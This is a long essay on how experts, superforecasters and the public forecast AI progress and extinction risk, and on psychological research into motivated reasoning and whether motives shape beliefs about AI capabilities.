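The organisers hoped that the superforecasters and domain experts would persuade each other, but the two groups finished far apart on the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100. The superforecasters put it at about 0.4% and the experts at 3%. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander writes that no amount of discussion could change minds on either side. The institute called some participants back in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they mostly kept their views. Alexander lowered his own estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%, still several times higher than either group's.

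He also quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took the risk from AI more seriously than most. McCluskey noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions, which left little time for the few that mattered most. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to Pearl's work, and the problem began to look solvable.

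This is one participant's account, but it suggests that people changed their minds when someone identified the specific obstacle they had in mind, which rarely happened. The two groups also gave similar forecasts for benchmark scores in 2030, so their dispute was not mainly about what models would be able to do. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose only from 0.38% to 1%. The benchmark surprises since 2022 are therefore weak evidence against either side's view of the risk. Accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

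### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, and many explained their forecasts in writing, so haste is not a good explanation for their errors.

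The second survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, a few weeks after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

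Many of those who gave low forecasts wrote that the current kind of language model could not do this, and that it would take "entirely new architectures". Several mentioned neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules of logic. One specialist wrote that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Within fifteen months OpenAI had released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

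The experts with high forecasts had said that gradual improvements to existing models would be enough, especially in combination with tools such as Lean and with human mathematicians. That fairly describes how Alpöge and Claude worked, which weakens a possible defense of the design claim, that the companies' internal models had gained the missing ingredient in the meantime.

Other reasons were sound but limited. A mathematician pointed out that an Olympiad contestant spends an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several people noted that models still scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but scores stayed that low for only about another year. One forecaster doubted the training method because it requires problems with a way to reward good answers, and nobody had yet developed these for mathematics beyond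 the level of human experts.

Many forecasters who gave low estimates also used a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Those who gave high estimates mostly ignored this figure or said that it no longer applied because of AI. They were right this time, but someone who ignores base rates on most subjects will forecast badly.

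### A rule that distorts the score

The last common reason was that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, which has nothing to do with what AI can do. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He took the question to mean that a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Institute says so. A solution would then have to be published by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, so he gave 2% for that year. For 2030 he gave 40%, twice the expert median, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that his company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

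On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", because OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution only in September 2026. A forecaster who gave 10% will then get a nearly perfect Brier score of (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. One who foresaw that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026 and gave 90%, without checking the resolution rule, will score 0.81.

So the experts' 10% partly reflects the Clay Institute's procedures. It also seems to partly reflect what they expected AI to be able to do, because anyone who applied the rule strictly would have ended near Mayland's 2%. The 20% figure for 2030 is a better guide to their expectations of AI, since it left more than three years for someone to publish a solution, and it now looks low. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He treats that as a forecast about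 AI and calls it "woefully off".

AI researchers had expected an even longer wait. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this calibre was about 2054. AI did so in 2026, about 28 years earlier, though a median estimate doesn't imply that the researchers thought such an early solution was impossible.

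The public forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis missed by less, but over a much shorter period. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Only days before Alpöge's announcement, that estimate was 2035 for a proof by a human or a machine. Häggström adds that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier.

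Forecasters on Metaculus expected faster progress. In *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, an older question that has since closed, 182 of them put the probability at 58%. Both the wording and the crowd differed from LEAP's, so it is unclear which explains the gap. Still, an informed person could have found respectable support for a probability much higher than 10%.

### Revision between surveys

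For how people revise, the best data come from a question that LEAP put to its panel twice, first in summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It concerned AI's impact on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the average answers of people who took part both times:

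| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. The superforecasters had started lower than the experts but moved more, closing about half of the gap. Their most common choice changed from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century.

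These movements are small, but it is hard to say how large they should have been. The question is about society in 2040, and nine months of better test scores should change that forecast less than a forecast of next year's scores. The second survey closed before the mathematical results of summer and autumn 2026, so it doesn't measure how people reacted to them. Almost as many people moved down as moved up, which suggests that some of the change is noise, since many people would give a slightly different answer to the same difficult question on another day.

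Repeated errors in one direction are better evidence of slow revision, because a forecaster who makes good use of past results should guess too high about as often as too low. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It notes that experts had also underestimated progress on benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

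A few months later the panel made a similar error about time horizons. The research organisation METR estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. The highest estimate was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

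The programming result looks less dramatic given that the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. A score of 33% means five correct solutions and 14% means about two, so a miss of four or five years was a difference of three problems. The four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, and three different problems between them.

Metaculus users did revise their Riemann forecast. Mowshowitz notes that it was still in the 2040s in July 2026, so it moved at least five years closer in about four months but remained nine years too late. He adds that many users do not keep their forecasts current, so the displayed date probably lagged behind what they believed, and forecasters on such a site may look more stubborn than they are.

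People can also revise too much. Mowshowitz describes a betting market on P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In the week after the Riemann proof, the price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. The odds went from 1:19 to about 1:1, so traders would have to think the Riemann proof was about 19 times as likely if someone were about to settle P versus NP as if nobody were. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, although he also thought 5% had been too low.

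In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thinks that was probably true then. But he had also suspected that the models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He dropped that suspicion after they solved important open problems in mathematics, and now says they are close to top human performance.

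### Forecasters who came close

The record is better for a group that predicted scores one year ahead. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts on five benchmarks with the results:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
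| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one, moderately low on another and far too low only on Cybench. Respondents' stated uncertainty was also reasonable. They could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and on average across the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges did.

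The overall FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and o3 raised the best known score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The accurate overall figure therefore combines an underestimate with a slight overreaction to news. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later.

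These respondents were unusual. The AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, half of them expected such machines by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Their forecasts were less accurate outside benchmarks. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

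Older records are mixed as well. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that entrants in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other signs of progress, such as computing power and counts of research papers. In 2016, a group of 352 AI researchers predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their predictions about six years later and judged that on the whole they had got the pace "just right".

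Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. On FrontierMath, one of his clearest examples, the median LEAP expert had expected a score of 75% by 2030, and the best model reached 94% by September 2026. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

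Such comparisons may make cautious forecasters look less accurate than they turn out to be, because a forecast for 2030 can prove too low by 2026 but cannot prove too high until 2030. The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament had a similar bias. It was about the year AI would first win gold, so only a success could settle it early. Forecasts scored on a fixed date, such as those in the AI Digest survey, avoid this bias and show smaller errors. The forecasts for mathematics were still too low, however, and slower progress later would not change that.

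### Underestimation and motive

None of these panels can show why people were wrong. Whether a person resisted the evidence depends on their own prior and likelihoods. LEAP records something close to the prior, but it doesn't record in advance how much people would change their minds if, say, a model doubled its time horizon within a month. Without that, we can't tell whether a change of 0.20 on Silver's scale is too small, too large or correct.

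Many of the underestimates were mistakes with no motive behind them. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to its earlier rate, so he often chose a figure halfway between. That was sensible when both trends were plausible, but the faster one continued and his forecasts were too low. He also admits that he had misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so improvement can be rapid even while scores are low.

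Todd had argued publicly in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so wishful thinking would more likely have made his forecasts too high than too low. The AI Digest's respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone, but their guesses for the companies' revenue were still only about half the actual figure.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters expected AI to beat them at forecasting sooner than other groups did. In a LEAP survey about ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, their median date was 2028, against 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Even 2028 may have been too late, because the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to de Neufville. Superforecasters gave the earliest date even though AI threatens to match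 the skill they are known for, which might seem to give them a personal reason to doubt it. They may know more about forecasting than the other groups do, and pride could still affect their views on other questions. To tell whether an error comes from a motive or an ordinary mistake, a study has to give people the same evidence while varying what they want to be true, and no forecasting panel has done that.

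## What is motivated reasoning, and how can it be told apart from honest updating?

Psychologists once assumed that people often believe things because they want to. In the 1970s, critics argued that every experiment offered as proof had another explanation. A student who blames a bad mark on an unfair exam may be protecting her pride, but if she has always done well before, an unfair exam is also a sensible guess. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda answered the critics with a theory of how wishes could change beliefs, and much of the later research builds on it. The classic experiments are about politics, health and self-image, not AI, but they involve the same difficulty of telling wishful beliefs from honest ones.

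### Kunda's theory

Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where someone wants a particular answer. A person can have both at once. In one experiment she reviews, people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to their expected date and remembered more about them, as people do when they want to be accurate, but they also liked that person more than the other two.

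Accuracy goals usually make people think harder. People who expect to justify their judgments to others rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, but Kunda noted that this works only if they know they will have to justify themselves before they see the information. Thinking harder also doesn't help people who lack a better method. Kunda suspected that when people also have a directional goal, extra effort might increase their bias, because it helps them build a better case for what they want to believe.

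On Kunda's account, people with a directional goal try to justify the conclusion they want in a way that would persuade a neutral observer, and they adopt it only if they succeed. Their preference affects which facts and rules come to mind, but they don't notice this, so they feel objective.

An experiment by William Klein and Kunda shows both the bias and its limits. Students expected to play a history trivia game with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent, and they first saw him answer a set of sample questions perfectly. Future partners rated his ability higher than future opponents did. The opponents still rated him above average because his perfect score was hard to ignore, but they rated the average student higher than the partners did and thought luck played a larger part in his score. Because the researchers assigned the roles at random, the two groups had no reason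 to hold different beliefs about him beforehand.

Wanting a belief to be true can affect several stages of reasoning, starting with the search for evidence. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) gave students 16 hidden arguments about gun control or affirmative action, each labeled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association, and let them open eight. They asked the students to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the issue to others. The most politically knowledgeable third of the students still chose 70% to 75% of their arguments from groups on their own side. Earlier studies of selective search had given mixed results, which Taber and Lodge attribute partly to dull topics.

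People may examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risks as serious. Among men, consumption made no such difference. If the heavy consumers had been less convinced because they knew more about caffeine or thought it safer, the men should have shown the same pattern.

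Memory can also be selective. In another experiment, researchers led some students to think that introverts do better academically, and others to think that extraverts do. When asked to recall their past behaviour, the students who had heard that introversion helps recalled more examples of their own introversion, and recalled them faster. But extraverts who heard the same thing still described themselves as extraverts, though slightly milder ones.

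The last stage is the choice of a standard. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the taxi in a hit-and-run accident was green. Readers learn how reliable the witness is and what share of the city's taxis are green, then estimate the probability that the taxi was green. Most people ignore the share. But people asked to answer as the green taxi company's lawyer used it, and gave a lower probability when green taxis were rare. Kunda cautions that playing a lawyer may just have made them think harder. Ruling that out would require showing that the same people ignore the share when it hurts their client. The same question arises when someone asks for a stricter test only after a language model has passed the old one. The stricter test may be better, but it matters whether the person would have asked for it if the model had failed.

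### Three classic experiments

The most famous experiment is in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states and the other compared murder rates over time, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding. Students read a summary of each result, then the details, criticisms and replies.

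Each side thought the study that supported its view was better conducted. After reading everything, supporters of capital punishment said they had come to favour it more, and opponents said they had come to favour it less. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014 and found the same pattern. The ratings below run from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
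|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Self-reported change in support for capital punishment | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

One detail of the 1979 results fits Kunda's theory well. Students on both sides reported moving towards a finding when they had seen only its summary. Opponents of capital punishment, for example, reported moving 0.4 points in its favour after reading that it deters murder. After reading the details and a list of criticisms, they reported moving 0.9 points against it. They seem to have accepted the unwelcome result until they had a reason to reject it.

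Taber and Lodge also tested how people treat arguments they dislike. After the search task, students rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, while a computer recorded their reading times. Students with strong opinions or a lot of political knowledge rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent 25% to 50% longer reading opposing ones. Students with weak opinions or little political knowledge showed little bias in their ratings. In the second of two experiments, students also wrote down their thoughts. They made many more comments on opposing arguments, and nearly all of those comments were critical.

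Taber and Lodge also reported that balanced arguments made some people's attitudes more extreme. They measured attitudes with six questions before and after the task, and the most knowledgeable third became about 27% more extreme on affirmative action. But they had no comparison group that read nothing, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the arguments.

The third experiment suggests that skill with numbers can make this worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment and asked what it showed. In one version, the experiment tested a cream for skin rashes:

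| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream looks effective if you compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse, or with the 107 non-users who got better. But only 75% of users got better, against 84% of non-users, so users were more likely to get worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both comparisons would mislead. They also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the data showed the cream worked.

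Numerate people did much better on the cream problem. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime rather than rashes getting better or worse. Their answers divided along political lines, most sharply among the most numerate.

Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that an ordinary citizen's opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on crime, but she can lose the trust of friends and coworkers if her opinion offends them. She therefore has a reason to look for evidence that supports what her group believes, and if she is good with numbers, she will find more of it. The researchers think few factual questions come to signal group membership in this way. For example, Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

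### The problem of prior beliefs

All these experiments face the objection that critics raised in the 1970s. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual study designs often fail to isolate a political motive. When researchers reverse a study's finding, they change both how welcome and how plausible it is to someone who already has an opinion. Naming the party that proposed a policy causes a similar problem. A Democrat who likes a policy less after learning that Republicans proposed it may be loyal to her party, or she may be using their support as a clue to what the policy will do.

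A calculation with Bayes' rule shows how much disagreement prior beliefs can produce without any motive. Suppose two people read a study which finds that capital punishment deters murder. Before reading it, one was 80% sure that it does and the other was 20% sure. Both think there is an even chance that the study is sound, and that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50%.

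The believer would have given a sound study a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of finding deterrence. The doubter would have given it 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. For a flawed study, the figure is 0.5 for both. After reading the result, each should revise the probability that the study is sound:

Believer: 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) = 60%

Doubter: 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) = 34%

The believer and the doubter both want only the truth, yet they now disagree about the quality of the same study. Both have moved towards its conclusion, the believer from 80% to 90% and the doubter from 20% to 37%. So when people in 1979 gave lower ratings to studies they disagreed with, that alone does not show they were protecting a belief.

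Real polarisation would be harder to excuse. If the believer and the doubter then read an equally credible study with the opposite finding, both should return to where they started, and neither should become more extreme. The claim that they polarise has become the weakest part of the 1979 conclusion. Lord and colleagues showed every student both studies, so they had no comparison group for either. They also asked students how much their views had changed, and people may answer by saying which side they are on. Guess and Coppock report that no repeat of the experiment has found polarisation when researchers measured attitudes directly before and after. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao had already concluded in *Effects of Evidence on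 Attitudes* (1996) that polarisation after mixed evidence is real but infrequent. They suggest that some apparent polarisation comes from people with no firm opinion who form a moderate one.

A related worry was that correcting a false belief would strengthen it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none had that effect. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) likewise finds that earlier research does not support claims that partisan bias is pervasive or inevitable. These results mainly count against the view that evidence is useless or harmful. They don't rule out motivated reasoning, since people who move in the right direction may still move too little because of what they want to be true.

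Kahan's experiment is harder to explain by prior beliefs, because participants were asked what the table showed, not whether the ban would really work. Still, a reader who at first glance sees a result she thinks unlikely has good reason to check the sums, and she may not check them if the result is what she expected. This is a poor way to read tables, but because numerate people are better at finding a mistake once they look, it could make their answers differ by politics more than less numerate people's do, even if nobody wanted either answer to be right.

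The dispute is partly about how far people may rely on their existing beliefs when they judge new evidence. Taber and Lodge think it makes some sense to be sceptical of a hostile argument, especially when it comes from a political opponent and the reader has thought about the issue for years. They also think that someone who twists every new fact to fit an old opinion has stopped responding to the world. An honest reader can use her prior to judge how likely a study is to be sound, as in the calculation above, but she can't assume that every study she dislikes is flawed.

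Kunda knew about the problem of prior beliefs, and including men in the caffeine experiment reduces it but doesn't remove it. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine might already have thought it safe for women in particular. Random assignment, as in the trivia game, is better, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to a political party or a profession.

### Thaler's test

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to study people who already have opinions. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes experiments in which he asked people questions with numerical answers, some on politically sensitive subjects such as crime and immigration. Each person gave a median guess, a number they thought the true answer was as likely to be above as below. They then received a message that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either a "true news" source, which always sends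 the correct message, or a "fake news" source, which always sends the wrong one. Without knowing which source had sent it, they estimated the probability that the message was true.

Suppose a woman's median guess for a crime statistic is 400, and she thinks each source equally likely. She receives the message "higher". The honest source would send it if the answer is above 400, which she thinks has a probability of 0.5. The dishonest source would send it if the answer is below 400, which also has a probability of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the message came from the honest source is:

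(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The calculation is the same for "lower", so she should trust both messages equally. This holds whether she is nearly certain that the answer lies between 395 and 405 or has almost no idea, and even if her guess is far too high. The method works only because the messages are about her median. If she had been told that the answer was above 300, and was already 80% sure of that, she should have given the message an 80% chance of being true, and the opposite message a 20% chance. Preferring the message that agreed with her would then have been rational.

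People in Thaler's experiment gave more credence to the message that favoured their political side than to the other message. His design rules out some ordinary errors as explanations. People in laboratory studies often revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, but here the rule requires no revision, so someone who revises too little would still give the correct answer. A tendency to favour whatever agrees with one's current belief can't explain the difference either, because neither message agrees with the median guess better than the other.

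The result depends on people reporting their medians correctly. If the woman says 400 but thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is higher, she should think a "higher" message is 60% likely to be true. Such mistakes could produce Thaler's result only if people's guesses tended to be less partisan than their real beliefs. That could happen if they wanted to seem fair, but not through ordinary carelessness. The same method would work for any question with a numerical answer, including a language model's score on a benchmark.

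### Dismissing a study without arguing with it

Thaler measured trust in a one-word message. In ordinary disputes, people can also dismiss a finding by complaining that it is badly written or that nobody should have studied the question. Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025), in *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, studied such complaints in five experiments with 7,040 American adults in total. Participants read short research summaries, some of which differed only in their conclusion, such as whether liberals or conservatives were more intolerant.

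In the largest experiment, participants rated how strongly they endorsed critical comments about a summary on a seven-point scale. Conservatives endorsed comments that the writing was unclear or needlessly complex about 1.5 points more strongly when the summary portrayed conservatives as intolerant than when it portrayed liberals that way. The difference for liberals was about half a point in the other direction. The gaps were somewhat larger for comments that the question was too complex for research or that data could never settle it.

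The last experiment added pairs of contradictory complaints. As a group, offended readers were more likely to agree that the finding was preposterous and that it was old news. They were also more likely to agree that the researchers were unintelligent and that they were using their high intelligence to manipulate people. Each participant saw only one complaint from each pair after a given summary, so the results do not show that the same people held contradictory views of the same study.

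The evidence was also weaker in the first two experiments, where the more offensive conclusion had little consistent effect on how confusing people found a summary, though it made them somewhat more likely to say that research could not answer the question. Even in the last experiment, the more offensive conclusion barely affected complaints about the clarity of a summary about male and female mentors.

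Clark and colleagues chose clarity because it should not depend on what the reader believes. Someone who doubts a finding may reasonably suspect that the sample was too small, but swapping "liberals" and "conservatives" does not make a sentence harder to read. The researchers concede that prior beliefs could explain many of their results. A conclusion may take more effort to follow because the reader expected a different one. Even so, the complaints about clarity are harder to excuse than the harsh ratings of 1979. Complaints that research can't answer the question are more ambiguous, since a reader who finds a result absurd might honestly conclude that the method doesn't suit the question.

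### What a study would have to show

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, list the question of how to identify a motivated judgment among those that researchers have still not settled. Klein and Kunda's trivia game and Thaler's questions come closest to an answer. Even they can only show that wishes affected a group of people, because nobody can observe what a particular person would have concluded if she had wanted something else. Before calling a belief motivated, a study should meet these conditions:

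- The researchers identify the wish separately from the belief it is supposed to explain. They assign it at random if they can. Party membership is a weak substitute, because, as Hutmacher and colleagues point out, some conservatives strongly favour policies against climate change.
- They record what people believed beforehand, including how far they trusted the source, or ask a question to which those beliefs make no difference.
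- They work out in advance how an honest person with the same beliefs would respond.
- They give the same evidence to people with different wishes, and find that the difference in response shrinks when less is at stake, as it did when the caffeine article described milder risks.
- They rule out general habits such as caution, haste or extra effort. The best evidence is that people use a rule when it supports the conclusion they want and drop it when it does not.
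- If they claim that evidence made people more extreme, they measure the belief directly before and after, and compare the change with that of people who saw no evidence.

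## Is there evidence that motives shape beliefs about AI capabilities?

Early in the debate about whether machines can think, Turing (1950) suggested that wishes lie behind some of the doubts. In the paper that proposed testing machines by conversation, he listed the objections he expected. One, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing thought that people seldom say this openly, but that the feeling affects most of those who think about the subject, because they like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected it to be strong in intellectual people, who value thinking more highly than others do. He did not think the argument needed refuting, and suggested consolation instead.

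Turing gave no evidence for this, and a few pages later he explained similar doubts without any motive. People told him that a machine would never have a sense of humour, use words properly or do something really new. He thought such claims came mostly from experience. A man who has seen thousands of machines, all ugly and useless for anything but one purpose, concludes that machines have to be like that. Turing compared him to English children, who have nothing to protect but still wrongly decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

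More recent writers have proposed four motives: a wish to keep humans special, worry about livelihood or professional standing, opposition to the companies that build AI, and fear of what capable AI would imply. Two of these appear in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), where Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that models such as ChatGPT already had the most important parts of general intelligence. They gave four reasons why most commentators would not say so: scepticism about the tests (which they called healthy), commitment to a rival theory of intelligence, devotion to human exceptionalism, and concern about the economic consequences.

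They supported the list with quotations from critics, but the quotations don't show why the critics hold their beliefs. Noam Chomsky and Gary Marcus, their examples of commitment to a rival theory, may hold their theories because they find the evidence convincing. A linguist who has argued for decades that language requires symbolic rules has both a strong prior against language models and a reputation that depends on being right, and both lead to the same conclusion about ChatGPT. Marcus, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, called the discussion of motives condescending and replied that language models hardly met the classical criteria for general intelligence. Whether he had a motive for making this argument about the criteria doesn't affect how good it is.

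### Keeping humans special

Researchers have run more experiments on this motive than on any other. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in it when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people who discussed the news often sounded defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Monin also kept hearing that each new advance was "not real intelligence". They suspected that people would change their idea of what makes someone human so that AI still fell short.

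To test this, they listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them to some degree, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. Then about 800 people read an article about either the "artificial intelligence revolution" or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 human attributes is to being human.

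People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. The result held in further experiments, and the project's five studies included 5,111 people in total. In one of the further experiments, merely mentioning that AI was advancing had the same effect.

Santoro and Monin also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes that humans share with machines, but this did not happen. People who had just read about AI's progress thought logic was as essential to being human as the others did. Such downgrading would have been the result closest to the accusation that sceptics move the goalposts, because people who do that typically say a skill never mattered once a machine has it.

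The increase for distinctive attributes can also be explained without a threat. Someone who has just read about Paris and is then asked what is essential to London will probably think of things that Paris lacks. More importantly, nobody in the main test said what AI could or could not do. A participant could believe that humour is central to human nature and also expect models to be funny by next year. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that the participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. They leave open whether people who use such models every day would respond the same way.

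Experiments on art come somewhat closer to beliefs about ability. In four experiments published in 2023, Kobe Millet and colleagues showed a total of 1,708 people the same artworks under different labels. People liked a work less when it was labeled as made by AI. They also found it less creative and felt less awe, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative.

A label saying that a machine made a work can give people relevant information, so judging the same work differently because of the label isn't necessarily a denial of what the machine did. A poem that a student copied from a book is less creative than the same poem by a student who made it up, and people don't need a motive to think so. If creativity depends partly on how someone made a thing, people may reasonably revise their opinion when they learn that a machine made it. Liking a work has even less to do with beliefs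 about capability, since a person can dislike every AI picture on principle and still agree that the technology can produce any picture she asks for.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, studied how people judge unlabelled pictures. In late 2024, Scott Alexander had posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. More than 11,000 people took part, and the median participant got 60% right. Participants also named a favourite. Of the 9,152 who had judged whether a human made their favourite, 76.6% thought so, compared with 54.6% of the other participants judging the same pictures. The gap was about as large for AI-generated favourites, and it appeared for all 50 pictures.

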